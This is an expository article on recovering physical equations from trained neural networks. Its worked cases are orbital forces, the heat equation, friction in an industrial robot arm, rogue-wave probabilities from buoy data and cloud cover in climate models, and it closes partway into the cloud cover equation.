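The network still didn't encode forces precisely. That changed when they limited how many earlier positions it could use, which is called its context length. Newton's law needs only two. If p is the planet's position relative to the sun and Δt is a short time step, then

p(next) ≈ 2p(now) − p(previous) − (Δt)² × GM × p(now) / r³

where M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. Fitting an ellipse, by contrast, becomes more reliable with more points.

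Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both the ellipse and the force. With a context of 100 positions, the probes recovered the length, width and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With a context of two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Intermediate lengths gave intermediate results. The networks with long contexts also made more accurate predictions, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training them for accuracy therefore did not favor the use of forces.

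This is a plausible explanation for the original failure, because that network could also use a long series of earlier positions, but it rests on analogy. Liu and colleagues trained their own networks on a simpler problem, with a single time step and a single value of GM. With GM fixed, the acceleration towards the star depends only on the planet's position, so the task did not require inferring the star's mass from the motion. The researchers also had to name each quantity before they could probe for it, and they didn't extract an equation from any network. A network using a third method, neither Kepler's nor Newton's, could have scored 0.9 on both sets of probes, and the results would not have identified that method.

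### Encoding a quantity and using it

Both replies to Vafa and colleagues depend on linear probes, and a probe can find a quantity that the network doesn't use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) checks probes by intervening in the network. In one test, the researchers took the direction that a probe had associated with a person's birth year in the language model Llama 2, replaced the activation along it with the value for a different person, and checked whether the predicted decade changed accordingly. The paper concludes that probes fitted without a penalty on large weights tend to find directions that fail this kind of test.

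Other networks have passed similar tests. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a network that plans taxi routes and encodes the taxi's current intersection. When the researchers changed the encoded intersection, the network's next move was correct for the new location in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when they inserted random intersections.

For orbits, the equivalent test would be to change the encoded force and check whether the next predicted position shifts by the amount given by Newton's law. A matching shift would give researchers a much better reason to extract a formula from that part of the network. Without one, a formula fitted to the probe's output would describe the probe rather than how the network predicts orbits.

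In the original paper, Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on the board game Othello and then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. The networks had learned to predict legal moves, and they seem to have kept the information this task required rather than the full state of the board. Similarly, a network that predicts a planet's positions could discard the planet's mass.

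### Ten measurements of temperature

Sometimes the reason for a failed extraction is much simpler. In the first version of their paper, Tan and colleagues trained two networks on the same ten data points from the heat equation, which describes how temperature u changes with time t and position x along a rod:

∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x²

The ends of the rod stay at zero and the starting temperature is sin(πx), so the exact solution is e^(−π²αt) sin(πx), with α set to 0.2. The two networks, one ordinary and one physics-informed, have the same structure but different training errors. The physics-informed network's error includes its distance from the data and penalties for violating the heat equation, the conditions at the ends and the starting temperature.

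Symbolic regression recovered the exact form of the solution from the physics-informed network, with constants correct to two decimal places, but did not recover it from the ordinary network. A later version of the paper gives the recovered formula as sin(3.144x) × e^(−1.981t), where the true constants are 3.142 and 1.974.

The ordinary network hadn't learned the solution. It had more than 2,000 weights and only ten points to fit, so many different functions would have matched the data. Its squared error over the whole rod was 0.0078, or 16% of the variation in temperature, while the physics-informed network's error was 0.0000074, or about 0.015%. If a search had returned the exact solution from the ordinary network, it would have misrepresented what that network had learned.

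The success also needs qualification, because the researchers gave the physics-informed network the equation and the starting temperature, which already contains sin(πx). Together with the conditions at the ends, these determine everything about the solution except the value of α, even without the ten data points. The method is useful when someone knows the equation but not its solution, though it would not have discovered the heat equation.

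### What a failed extraction can mean

The orbit network predicted positions extremely accurately but did poorly on forces, which the researchers tried to turn into a formula. A plot of predicted against true forces would have shown, without any symbolic regression, that the network wasn't following Newton's law. When an extraction fails to find an expected law, the first thing to check is whether the network gives the right values for the output being turned into a formula. If it doesn't, the failure is weak evidence about equation extraction and may only reflect too little data or damage from fine-tuning.

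If the values are right and the search still fails, the problem is probably the building blocks or the search itself. A control like the nearest-neighbour predictor can test them, provided its outputs are about as noisy as the network's. The orbit control used nearly exact forces, so it does not show whether the search would have found Newton's law in forces that were, say, 25% off.

When the values are wrong but follow some regular pattern, the search may have the wrong input variables. The orbit search could use only the two masses and the distance. If the network's predicted force also depended on the planet's speed, no formula in those three variables could match it, however long the formula was. For example, in units where GM = 1, a planet at distance 1 from its star moves at speed 1 on a circular orbit, but at speed 1.22 on an ellipse twice as long. The masses and the distance are the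 same in both cases, so any formula in those variables must give both planets the same force, even if the network gives them different forces. The search would then return whatever reduces the error slightly, possibly something close to a constant, like one of the five formulas.

Researchers can check whether the chosen inputs are missing something by picking out points where those inputs are almost identical and comparing the network's outputs. If the outputs differ a lot, the inputs are incomplete, and a longer search or more building blocks won't help. For the orbit network, the probes by Liu and colleagues suggest adding the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse, which a network with a long context may be using. A search that includes these inputs might find a regular formula where the masses and distance gave only noise.

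## Friction in an industrial robot: formulas for some parts of a network

*Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems* (Seabourne and Cicirello, 2026) describes a network whose parts output physical quantities from the start, unlike the orbit network, which researchers had to fine-tune or probe before they could look for a force in it. Seabourne and Cicirello trained their network on the movements of a robot arm and then tried to replace each part with formulas. This barely reduced accuracy for the parts that describe mass and gravity, but reduced it a good deal for friction.

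The arm is a KUKA KR300, an industrial robot that has six joints and weighs 1,120 kg. For *Dataset and Baseline for an Industrial Robot Identification Benchmark*, Weigand, Götz and colleagues (2022) recorded 73 minutes of its motion to test modelling methods. They designed 36 one-minute movements, ran each one twice and reserved three of the movements for testing. The task is to predict each motor's torque (turning force) from the angles, speeds and accelerations of the joints. The researchers estimated the torques from the motors' currents, so the figures include the torque needed to overcome friction in the gears.

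### Mass, potential energy and friction

The torques τ on a rigid arm follow the equation

τ = M(q)a + c(q, v) + ∇V(q) − Q(q, v)

where q, v and a are the angles, speeds and accelerations of the six joints. M, the mass matrix, is a six-by-six table that gives the torque needed at each joint to accelerate each of the joints. It depends on the pose, because an outstretched arm is harder to swing than a folded one. The centrifugal and Coriolis torques, c, follow from M by differentiation. V is the potential energy, and its slope ∇V is the torque that holds the arm up against gravity. Q is the friction.

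A Lagrangian neural network learns M and V and gets the rest of the frictionless mechanics by differentiating them. Seabourne and Cicirello added a network for friction, and called the result a dissipative Lagrangian neural network. Its friction has the form

Q = −D(q, v)v

where D is another six-by-six matrix. The network can only produce a D for which vᵀDv is positive whenever the arm moves, so friction always removes energy, and it is zero when the arm is at rest. A similar restriction on M keeps the kinetic energy positive. For the robot, the researchers also included a friction term that switches direction abruptly when a joint reverses, since smooth networks are bad at sudden jumps.

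Because friction must be zero at rest, the friction part can't include any of the torque due to gravity. Suppose we know the torques for every motion. If we hold the pose and speeds fixed and vary the accelerations, only M(q)a changes, so the torques determine M, and M determines c. When the arm is at rest and not accelerating, c and Q are zero, so the torque equals ∇V. This determines V up to a constant, which doesn't affect the torques. The torque left after subtracting M(q)a, c and ∇V is friction.

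Without this condition, the friction network could account for some or all of the gravity torque without changing the predicted torques. A formula for V would then describe an arbitrary share of the potential energy. *Structured Mechanical Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2020) describes an earlier design of this kind, with an unrestricted network for friction and input forces.

Seabourne and Cicirello point out that their proof requires exact torques for all motions, and that training on limited, noisy data may not recover the true parts. A real arm also violates the condition, because a stationary joint can stick and the friction law that Weigand and colleagues use for this robot includes a constant offset. A constant torque is the slope of a linear potential, so the network can only represent that offset as part of V. The learned potential may therefore contain some friction.

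### Sparse regression over a library of terms

Seabourne and Cicirello used the regression step of SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) to extract formulas from the recorded outputs of each part. *Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015) introduced SINDy for finding differential equations.

SINDy starts from a library of candidate terms that the user writes down. It fits a weighted sum of all the terms by ordinary least squares, sets every coefficient below a cutoff to zero, and refits the remaining terms. It repeats this until the list of terms stops changing. Brunton and colleagues assume that only a few terms matter, which they say holds for many physical systems.

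This is much faster than evolving expression trees as PySR does, but it can only add up terms that are already in the library. It can't adjust a constant inside a term, such as the s in e^(−v/s). Which terms fall below the cutoff also depends on the units. The coefficient of a squared angle is about 3,300 times smaller in degrees than in radians, so a change of units alone could remove the term.

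The table shows the libraries for the robot. A mass matrix for six joints has 21 distinct entries, and M₁₁ relates the base joint's torque to that joint's acceleration.

| Part | Candidate terms | Number of candidates | Number kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M₁₁ | constant, angles, products of two angles | 21 | 7 |
| V | the same, plus products of three angles | 56 | 21 |
| Friction at each joint | the joint's speed, the sign of its speed | 2 | 1 or 2 |

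The researchers left out terms that would violate the laws of physics. For example, turning the whole arm about its vertical base doesn't raise or lower it, so V can't depend on the first angle. They knew the true M and V consist mainly of sines and cosines, but chose polynomials because they wanted a model that runs quickly.

The formula for friction at the base joint is −3.99v₁ − 0.865 sgn(v₁), where sgn is 1 for forward motion and −1 for backward motion. The first term is viscous friction, which grows with speed, and the second is Coulomb friction, which has a constant size. At joints 2 and 3, only the Coulomb term remained. The mass matrix is much longer than the friction law, with 92 terms across its 21 entries.

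### Accuracy of the hybrid model

Seabourne and Cicirello tested two sets of replacements. One was a hybrid model with formulas for M and V and the original network for friction, and the other used formulas throughout. Here is how these and several other models did on the test movements:

| Model | Average R² for the six torques |
| --- | --- |
| Full dissipative network | 88.8% |
| Hybrid: formulas for M and V, neural friction | 88.4% |
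| Single unconstrained network | 88.1% |
| Formulas throughout | 81.5% |
| Lagrangian network with an unrestricted force | 74.4% |
| Linear model | 62.0% |
| Lagrangian network without friction | 57.5% |

With only three test movements, I wouldn't read much into differences of less than a point between the top three models.

The last row shows how much friction matters for this arm. *Newtonian and Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar result for another industrial robot, where a Lagrangian network needed an additional network for friction unless sensors measured the joint torques directly.

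The restriction may account for only part of the 14-point gap between the full network and the one with an unrestricted force, because the full network also had the built-in jump at reversals, which the other one lacked.

The hybrid took 0.155 milliseconds per prediction on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.494 for the full network, because a computer can evaluate the derivatives of a polynomial directly. Researchers have also replaced layers of language models with formulas. In the robot hybrid, the formulas cover the parts that engineers could already have derived from the arm's dimensions and masses, while a network still models friction, the part they understand least. Seabourne and Cicirello suggest taking M and V from known physics where possible and learning only the friction. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026) lists several models that do the reverse, learning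 the mechanics with a neural network and using a standard formula for friction.

The scores in the table all measure accuracy against recorded torques, not fidelity to the network. An R² of 88.8% corresponds to a typical error of about 33% of the torques' standard deviation, and 88.4% to about 34%. The predictions of two models with those errors could differ by anywhere from about 1% to 67% of the standard deviation. The single unconstrained network also scored about the same as the hybrid, but that doesn't mean the hybrid's formulas explain that network. To measure fidelity, the researchers would have to compare each formula with the outputs of the part it replaced, on poses not used for fitting.

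### Whether friction has a formula

Replacing the neural friction with the two-term law raised the unexplained variation from 11.6% to 18.5%, so the friction network computes something useful that the law does not include. Seabourne and Cicirello tried adding v|v|, v³ and a dependence on the pose, but none of these improved on the two-term law.

This rules out only a few short formulas. At each joint, the library contained only that joint's own speed, whereas the network's friction can depend on the speeds of all six. The library also lacked the saturating term in the law that Weigand and colleagues use, fₐ tanh(f_b v), which levels off at high speed. Many friction laws include the Stribeck effect, where friction falls as a joint starts to move and rises again at higher speeds. The usual formula for this effect is an exponential containing constants that SINDy can't tune.

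Short friction formulas exist for narrower conditions. In *Interpretable Robotic Friction Learning via Symbolic Regression*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) ran symbolic regression on measurements from a lighter KUKA arm, without a neural network. They moved one joint at a time at constant speed and averaged out the effect of the load. For joint 2, PySR found a formula of complexity 15 with an average error of 0.041 newton-metres, compared with 0.134 for a standard law with separate constants for each direction.

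When Scholl and colleagues gave the search the load as an input instead of averaging it out, PySR's error was 1.29. Another program reached 1.03 with a formula of complexity 63. When all the joints moved at once, the formulas were slightly off, so the researchers added a correction fitted to one further movement. Each formula describes friction under particular conditions, and there is little sign so far of one short law that covers them all.

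Friction may also depend on variables that none of these formulas include. *Linear viscoelastic rheological FrBD models* (2026) cites experiments by Hess and Soom in which friction at a given speed was lower while the motion was slowing down than while it was speeding up. A formula in only pose and speed can't capture this difference. The dissipative network has the same limitation, as Seabourne and Cicirello acknowledge, and its errors were largest at low speeds. Weigand and colleagues add that the robot's friction changes with temperature, which isn't an input either. Even a formula that matched the friction network exactly would therefore leave out these effects.

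### Polynomials in place of sines and cosines

The polynomials for M and V did well although they have the wrong form. The potential energy shows why. If every joint except joint 4 is at zero, the extracted V gives a gravity torque on joint 5 of

−1.85 + 0.784q₄²

with q₄ in radians. In this pose the forearm is horizontal and joint 4 rotates it about its own axis, so the true torque should be proportional to cos(q₄). Near zero, −1.85 cos(q₄) is close to −1.85 + 0.925q₄², which is almost the same formula. The smaller coefficient in the extracted version is what we would expect from a fit over a wider range.

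| Angle of joint 4 | Extracted formula | −1.85 cos(q₄) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | −1.85 | −1.85 |
| 60° | −0.99 | −0.93 |
| 90° | 0.08 | 0 |
| 120° | 1.59 | 0.93 |
| 180° | 5.89 | 1.85 |
| 350° | 27.4 | −1.82 |

The experiments kept joint 4 within 180° of zero, but the robot can turn it to 350° in either direction. At 350° the arm is in the same pose as at −10°, where the formula gives −1.83, so it should give the same value at both angles. No polynomial except a constant can repeat every 360°, because a repeating function takes the same value infinitely often and a non-constant polynomial of degree n takes any value at most n times. Far enough from zero, the polynomial's highest power dominates and the predicted torque grows without limit.

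The network doesn't have this fault because it receives the sine and cosine of each angle, so its outputs at 350° and −10° are identical. The formula must therefore misrepresent the network badly for at least one of those angles.

The formula for M₁₁ fails more obviously. With joint 2 at −30° and joint 3 at −110°, limits used in the experiments, it gives 7.4 (with the other joints at zero). At the mechanical limits of −50° and −202°, it gives −4.6. This is physically impossible because the arm would have negative kinetic energy when it turns about its base. The network's construction keeps M₁₁ above 0.1 in every pose, so the formula is off by at least 4.7 here. Seabourne and Cicirello acknowledge that their extraction doesn't preserve the restrictions on M and V, and they leave this problem for future work.

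Polynomials in speed carry the same risk. The formula PySR found for Scholl and colleagues contains −4.283v⁴, which outweighs the other terms above a speed of about 1.7. Above that speed, the predicted friction would push the joint along instead of slowing it down.

A large library can lead to large errors even on ordinary test movements. In *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics*, Mower, Zong and Bou-Ammar (2025) applied SINDy to measurements from a different arm, using a library of 1,275 candidate terms built from 49 inputs and all products of two of them. They trained on three one-minute movements and tested on a fourth. Depending on the joint, SINDy's relative error was between 0.03 and 0.18 on the training data but between 4 and 60 on the test data. PySR fitted the training data less closely, but its test errors were between 0.18 and 0.55.

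Sines and cosines would repeat correctly after a full turn, but they would need a much larger library than polynomials. Gravity can involve a constant, a sine or a cosine for each of five joints, which gives 3⁵ = 243 products, compared with 56 polynomial terms. M₁₁ can also involve the sine and cosine of twice each angle, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 products, compared with 21 polynomial terms. Many of these products would have coefficients of zero for a real arm, and an engineer could use the arm's geometry to rule them out before the regression.

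## Rogue waves: an equation for a probability with no known law

Physicists have several competing theories about the chance of a rogue wave but no agreed equation for it, whereas they know the equation of motion for a robot arm even if they can't write down its friction. Häfner, Gemmrich and Jochum (2023), in *Machine-Guided Discovery of a Real-World Rogue Wave Model*, trained networks to predict the chance of a rogue wave from buoy records and then extracted an equation from one of the networks.

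A rogue wave is one whose height is more than twice the significant wave height. The significant wave height is four times the standard deviation of the sea surface elevation, which is roughly the average height of the highest third of the waves. Because the definition is relative, a 50 cm wave in a 20 cm sea is as much a rogue wave as a 20 m wave in an 8 m sea (Häfner, 2022, *An Ocean of Data*).

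The sea surface is approximately a sum of many waves of different frequencies, and rogue waves can arise by chance when the crests coincide. If the waves don't interact and their frequencies are almost the same, the probability that a wave exceeds k times the significant height is exp(−2k²). This is the Rayleigh distribution, and for k = 2 it gives one wave in 3,000.

Real seas contain a wider range of frequencies, so a deep trough doesn't always follow a high crest. The crest-trough correlation r, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly crest height and trough depth are related. M. A. Tayfun's 1990 formula gives a probability of approximately exp(−16/(1 + r)). This equals the Rayleigh value at r = 1 but is only one in 43,000 at r = 0.5. Other theories add corrections for interactions between waves, and researchers disagree about how much these interactions matter in the real ocean.

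### From buoy records to 24 networks

The data came from 158 buoys off the coasts of the United States and its territories, which had recorded 1.4 billion waves over a combined 700 years. Häfner and colleagues reduced this to 12.9 million records, each pairing a description of the sea with the highest of the next 100 waves. Just over 100,000 of these records, about 0.8%, contain a rogue wave. To convert the probability p̂ for 100 waves into a probability p for one wave, they used

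p = 1 − (1 − p̂)^(1/100)

which gives about one rogue wave in 13,000. The conversion assumes that rogue waves occur independently, so it underestimates the risk where high waves come in groups.

The researchers chose the networks' inputs from wave theory. They drew a diagram of the suspected causes of rogue waves and listed the measurable properties of the sea through which each cause should act. Besides r, the main candidates were:

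- steepness ε, which compares the waves' height with their length
- relative depth D̃, the water depth divided by the wavelength
- directional spread σ_θ, the range of directions in which the waves travel
- bandwidth σ_f, the range of their frequencies

They had no adequate data on local winds, currents or the shape of the seabed.

They also restricted how the inputs could interact. Each network sorts its inputs into one to three groups, computes a separate function of each group and adds up the results:

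log(p/(1 − p)) = f₁(group 1) + f₂(group 2) + … + b

The left-hand side is called the log-odds, and b is a constant. The network can combine the inputs within a group in any way, but it only adds the contributions of different groups. Häfner and colleagues trained 24 such networks with different inputs and groupings.

### Stability as a test of causes

A network can predict well by using an input that merely accompanies the real cause. Suppose steep waves and some other cause of rogue waves usually occur together in winter but not in summer. A network that uses steepness as a stand-in for the other cause will learn one relationship from winter data and a different one from summer data. A network that uses the other cause itself should learn the same relationship from both.

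Häfner and colleagues turned this idea, known as invariant causal prediction, into a score. They took data that they had not used for training and picked out subsets such as summer, winter, deep water, shallow water and seas with significant heights above 3 m. They retrained each network on each subset and compared its predictions there with those of the original network:

E_k² = average over subset k of (log-odds from retrained network − log-odds from original network)²

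The invariance error E is the square root of the average of E_k² over all the subsets. An error of 0.1 means that retraining typically changes the predicted odds by about 10%.

They measured how well each network predicted by its gain in log-likelihood over a forecast that gives every record in a subset the same average probability. The table shows six of the 24 networks. The index R combines directional spread with another measure of bandwidth, and a vertical bar separates groups of inputs.

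| Inputs | Prediction score × 10⁴ | Invariance error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r | 4.51 | 0.082 |
| ε, D̃, R | −0.13 | 0.248 |
| r \| ε, D̃, R | 5.41 | 0.106 |
| r \| ε, σ_θ, σ_f, D̃ (chosen) | 6.06 | 0.113 |
| Eight inputs in one group | 6.60 | 0.170 |
| Eleven inputs in one group | 6.51 | 0.195 |

A network with r as its only input gets 74% of the chosen network's prediction score. Adding inputs generally improves prediction but makes the network less stable, which Häfner and colleagues interpret as evidence that the larger networks rely on non-causal associations. They chose the five-input network because a small gain in either prediction or stability would require a large loss in the other.

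Their interpretation is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. A network with more inputs has more freedom to fit noise, and some of the subsets are small. The two smallest contain 25 million waves each, or about 2,000 rogue waves at the average rate. Retraining a flexible network on so few rogue waves would change its predictions even if every input were a cause. The unmeasured winds and currents also differ between subsets, which could change the relationship between the measured causes and the risk.

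Three of the subsets are also weak tests of causation, because they select seas by steepness or directional spread, which are inputs to the chosen network. Selecting records by an input changes how often each value occurs, but not the probability of a rogue wave at a given set of inputs. A network that had learned those probabilities correctly would therefore pass whether or not its inputs cause rogue waves.

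Still, the invariance error reflects more than a network's size. The network without r has only three inputs, yet it is the least stable of the 24, and its predictions are slightly worse than simply using the average rate. Both results would be expected if its inputs were proxies for a missing cause.

Stability can't be the only criterion either, because, as Häfner notes, a model that always gives the same probability is perfectly stable. Balancing the two measures takes judgement. In an earlier draft in Häfner's thesis, which used slightly different data splits and candidates, the chosen network used R in both groups and didn't use σ_θ or σ_f directly.

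### The extracted equation

Symbolic regression on the raw records would have had to find a pattern in yes-or-no outcomes, more than 99% of which were "no". The network had already turned these outcomes into a smooth function of the sea state, which gave PySR a much cleaner target, but any mistake in the network also became part of that target.

PySR searched for a formula for the logarithm of the network's probability. Häfner and colleagues allowed arithmetic, logarithms, reciprocals, squares and square roots, and gave more weight to sea states where the network was more certain. The result, with constants rounded to two digits, is

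P = exp[ −12 + 3.8r − ½ log σ_θ + 66ε² − √ε − 0.23ε/(D̃σ_f) ]

where σ_θ is in radians. Each term multiplies the risk by a factor. The table shows the contribution of each term to the exponent in two seas. The first is an example from the paper, a gentle and very regular swell with r = 0.88, σ_θ = 13°, ε = 0.008, D̃ = 0.6 and σ_f = 0.14. The second is an invented, more irregular sea with r = 0.6, σ_θ = 40°, ε = 0.06, D̃ = 1 and σ_f = 0.25.

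| Term | Suggested physical reading | Regular swell | Irregular sea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −12 + 3.8r | Waves adding up by chance | −8.66 | −9.72 |
| −½ log σ_θ | None in existing quantitative theory | +0.74 | +0.18 |
| 66ε² | Weak interactions between waves | +0.00 | +0.24 |
| −√ε | Wave breaking, or an artifact of the buoys | −0.09 | −0.24 |
| −0.23ε/(D̃σ_f) | Shallow-water effects | −0.02 | −0.06 |
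| Probability | | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 15,000 |

For the regular swell, the network's probability is also one in 3,000, so the equation reproduces it there.

The first term matters most. An increase of 0.6 in r multiplies the risk by ten. Häfner and colleagues regard this term as a rediscovery of Tayfun's formula, because −16/(1 + r) is approximately −12 + 4r when r is close to 1. I'd call it a resemblance rather than a rediscovery, because even the very regular swell has an r of only 0.88. A straight line fitted to Tayfun's exponent between r = 0.4 and r = 0.9 has a slope of about 6, so the equation is noticeably less sensitive to r than Tayfun's formula over that range. The other terms may account for part of r's effect, and noise in the measurements of r would also flatten the equation's slope.

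The chosen network keeps r in a separate group and can only add its effect to that of the other inputs, so r having its own term in the equation isn't a discovery.

The second term divides the risk by the square root of the directional spread, so the predicted probability grows without limit as the spread approaches zero. Häfner labels this term "Nonsensical (?)" in the slides for a talk, *Occam's Machete*. The paper suggests replacing it with (1 − σ_θ)/(1 + σ_θ), which differs from the original term by about 5% between 20° and 90° but never exceeds 1. The data contain almost no seas with a spread below 0.2 radians (11°), so they can't show which form is better for waves that all travel in one direction.

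The two terms that contain only steepness have opposite effects on the risk. Together they lower it slightly when ε is below 0.06 and raise it by about 40% when ε is 0.1. Their presence isn't evidence of two separate mechanisms, because Häfner and colleagues picked the formula by hand from PySR's list and considered only formulas with all five inputs and at least two terms containing steepness. They had a physical reason for this rule, since steepness should act through more than one mechanism.

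In the last term the wavelength cancels, because steepness is proportional to height divided by wavelength and relative depth is depth divided by wavelength. What remains is

−1.4 × (significant wave height / water depth) / σ_f

The ratio of height to depth is central to the theory of shallow-water waves. For waves with a significant height of 2 m in 10 m of water and a bandwidth of 0.2, this term reduces the risk to about a quarter. Breaking could explain the reduction, because the seabed forces the tallest waves to break first. The term lacks the directional spread, which existing theory usually pairs with 1/σ_f, so Häfner and colleagues suspect that the term is incomplete.

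In a Niels Bohr Institute press release, *AI finds formula on how to predict monster waves*, Jochum described the equation as easy to understand and to relate to the laws of physics. That is fair for the first and third terms and partly fair for the last, but the directional term has not yet been related to physical laws.

### Network, equation and theory on new buoys

Häfner and colleagues tested the models on buoys left out of training and selection. The network scored higher than the equation in every subset, by what they call a small margin. The paper plots these scores but doesn't list them, so it gives no numerical value for the difference.

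Both models beat the existing theories in every subset except one. The Rayleigh distribution and a theory that corrects it for interactions between waves greatly overestimated the number of rogue waves because neither accounts for r. Tayfun's formula and a hybrid of the two approaches came closer.

The exception was seas where the waves are long and high relative to the water's depth. The equation's last term dominates in very shallow water, so the suspicion that it is incomplete seems justified. The network also did no better than theory in these seas, which suggests that the problem began before the extraction.

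The comparison also favours the learned models because they trained on the same type of buoy that supplied the test data, so they could learn the instrument's errors along with the behaviour of the sea. Breunung and Balachandran (2024), in *Prediction of freak waves from buoy measurements*, note that buoys tend to slip sideways around large crests, which a theory of waves can't account for. The equation might therefore lose some of its advantage when the measurements come from a laser or a radar.

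A probability forecast also needs good calibration, meaning that about 1% of the records given a 1% probability should contain a rogue wave. Häfner and colleagues grouped the forecasts by probability and compared the predicted log-odds with the observed ones. The equation's typical error on the new buoys was 0.14 in the log-odds, or about 15% in the odds. The network's listed error is 0.044, but it comes from the data used to select the network, so comparing the two errors doesn't show how much the extraction worsened calibration.

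### A small loss against an unknown best score

Even a perfect forecast of rogue waves would be wrong about individual waves, whereas a network that perfectly predicted the force between two particles would have zero error. In a sea where 1% of records contain a rogue wave, the best possible forecast is 1%, and nobody can tell from a single record whether it should have been 1% or 2%.

The prediction scores are tiny for this reason. A forecast of 0.8% for every record has an average log loss of about 0.046, and the chosen network's gain of 0.0006 is only about 1% of that. This gain could still be most of what is possible, because the maximum depends on how much the true probability varies from sea to sea, which nobody knows. The network achieves nearly all of the possible gain if the maximum is 0.0007, but only a tenth if it is 0.006, and an equation that closely matches the network achieves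 about the same share. Häfner likewise says in the thesis that the score can only compare models on the same data.

An average score can also hide large local errors. Suppose the equation gives a probability of 2% in seas where the true value is 1%, and these seas make up 1% of the records. This would lower its average score by about 0.00003, or 5% of the network's gain. The equation could therefore be wrong by a factor of two in the seas a ship's captain cares about and still score only slightly lower. Noise also limits how well any search can recover a formula, even when one exists.

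The idea of a true law is also difficult here because the probability depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who knew the position and speed of every nearby wave could say fairly confidently whether a rogue wave would arrive in the next minute, but someone who knows only five averages can't. A perfect equation in r, ε, D̃, σ_θ and σ_f would give the probability based on those five numbers, and adding a sixth input could change that probability.

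Breunung and Balachandran gave a network more information, 20 minutes of a buoy's raw movement, and trained it to predict whether a rogue wave would follow one minute later. Half the records preceded a rogue wave and half didn't. The network was right 72% of the time for waves above twice the significant height, and 76% of the time for waves above 2.2 times that height. These figures may be somewhat too high, because each record was scaled by a significant height calculated from half an hour that included the rogue wave itself, which could have carried information about the outcome. The study also used a different score, so it doesn't show how much useful information the five averages leave out, but it does give a reason to doubt that they contain all of it.

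### Later work on the main input

Later studies have tested and used r more than the equation. Their results fit an earlier analysis by the same team, *Real-world rogue wave probabilities* (2021), which found r to be by far the most important property of the sea for predicting rogue waves. In *Generation mechanism and prediction of an observed extreme rogue wave* (2022), Gemmrich and Cicon analysed 28 months of data from two other buoys. The rate of rogue waves rose from one in 110,000 at the lowest values of r to one in 16,000 at the highest. The Benjamin–Feir index, a traditional indicator based on steepness and bandwidth, was practically useless. *A probabilistic prediction of rogue waves* (Gemmrich, Cicon and colleagues, 2023) then introduced a forecast for the northeast Pacific that converts predicted values of r into probabilities, without the equation's other four inputs.

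Azevedo, Marcon and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue wave indicators from global models and buoy data*, however, examined 81 rogue waves at four buoys and concluded that the value of r alone is a poor indicator, since it often reaches the same level without a rogue wave. This is compatible with the equation, which gives a probability of only about one in 3,000 even for a very regular swell. They found that changes in r were a better indicator, as r usually fell below 0.5 and then rose quickly above 0.6 before a rogue wave. To be useful for warnings, that pattern would also have to be uncommon when no rogue wave follows. Even if it is, the extracted equation can't represent it, however accurate its constants are, because its inputs describe the sea at only one time.

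## Cloud cover: how much accuracy each added term buys

Climate modellers have a similar problem with clouds. They know the average conditions over a large area but need a quantity that depends on the details within it. Climate models that simulate decades typically divide the atmosphere into cells 50 to 100 km wide, and clouds may fill only part of a cell. The fraction they fill, called the cloud cover, affects how much sunlight the cell reflects and how much heat it traps, so errors in it spread to the rest of the simulated climate.

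No known law gives a cell's cloud cover from its averages, and an exact one may not exist. The same amount of cloud water can form one thick cloud or many thin ones, so two cells with identical averages can have different cloud cover. The best possible formula would give the mean cover of all cells with the same averages.

Grundner, Beucler and colleagues compared traditional formulas, new equations and neural networks for modeling cloud cover in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization* (2023). Beucler, Grundner and colleagues used largely the same models in *Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value* (2024) to work out what each increase in complexity contributes.

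### Training data from a finer simulation

The data came from two 40-day simulations of the global atmosphere with cells about 2.5 km wide, small enough to represent large storms directly. The researchers dropped the first ten days of each simulation and averaged the rest over cells 80 km wide, each covering about a thousand of the small ones. They counted a small cell as completely cloudy if it contained more than 1 mg of condensate (liquid water or ice) per kilogram of air, and as clear otherwise. This simple rule determines cloud cover at 2.5 km, but the equation for cloud cover at 80 km is unknown.

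Grundner and colleagues had 24 possible inputs, including relative humidity, temperature, pressure, wind speed, cloud water, cloud ice and how quickly these change with height. To find the most useful ones, they started with none and repeatedly added the input that most improved a neural network. The first five added were relative humidity, cloud ice, cloud water, temperature and how quickly relative humidity changes with height.

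The researchers gave these five inputs to PySR and to GP-GOMEA, another program that evolves formulas. From about 600 results, they kept readable formulas that had an R² above 0.9 and obeyed most of a list of physical rules. One rule was that more humid air shouldn't have less cloud.

In the table, the typical error is the root-mean-square error in percentage points of cloud cover. Parameter counts for the networks are approximate.

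| Model | Inputs | Parameters | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sundqvist scheme | 4 | 8 | up to 25 |
| Best linear formula | up to 10 | up to 12 | 15.8 |
| Best polynomial | up to 10 terms | up to 12 | 13.8 |
| Best GP-GOMEA equation | 4 | 13 | 11.0 |
| Simpler PySR equation | 5 | 10 | 10.3 |
| Chosen PySR equation | 5 | 11 | 10.2 |
| Network | 4 | 1,000 | 9.8 |
| Network | 5 | 1,000 | 8.1 |
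| Network for the whole air column | 163 | 110,000 | 5.8 |
| Network with all local inputs | 24 | 10,000 | 5.5 |

The Sundqvist scheme is the standard cloud cover formula in ICON, the climate model that Grundner and colleagues wanted to improve. In this scheme, cloud cover rises with relative humidity above a threshold. Beucler and colleagues found that a linear formula in humidity and temperature, with only three parameters, was more accurate.

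### The equation

The chosen equation has ten fitted constants. The count of 11 includes the rule that a cell without condensate has no cloud. With rounded constants, the cloud cover C is

C = 0.44 + 1.16h − 0.0145t + 2.03h² + 0.00066t²h + 0.2g²(g + 3) − 1/(w/1.16 + i/0.31 + 1.06)

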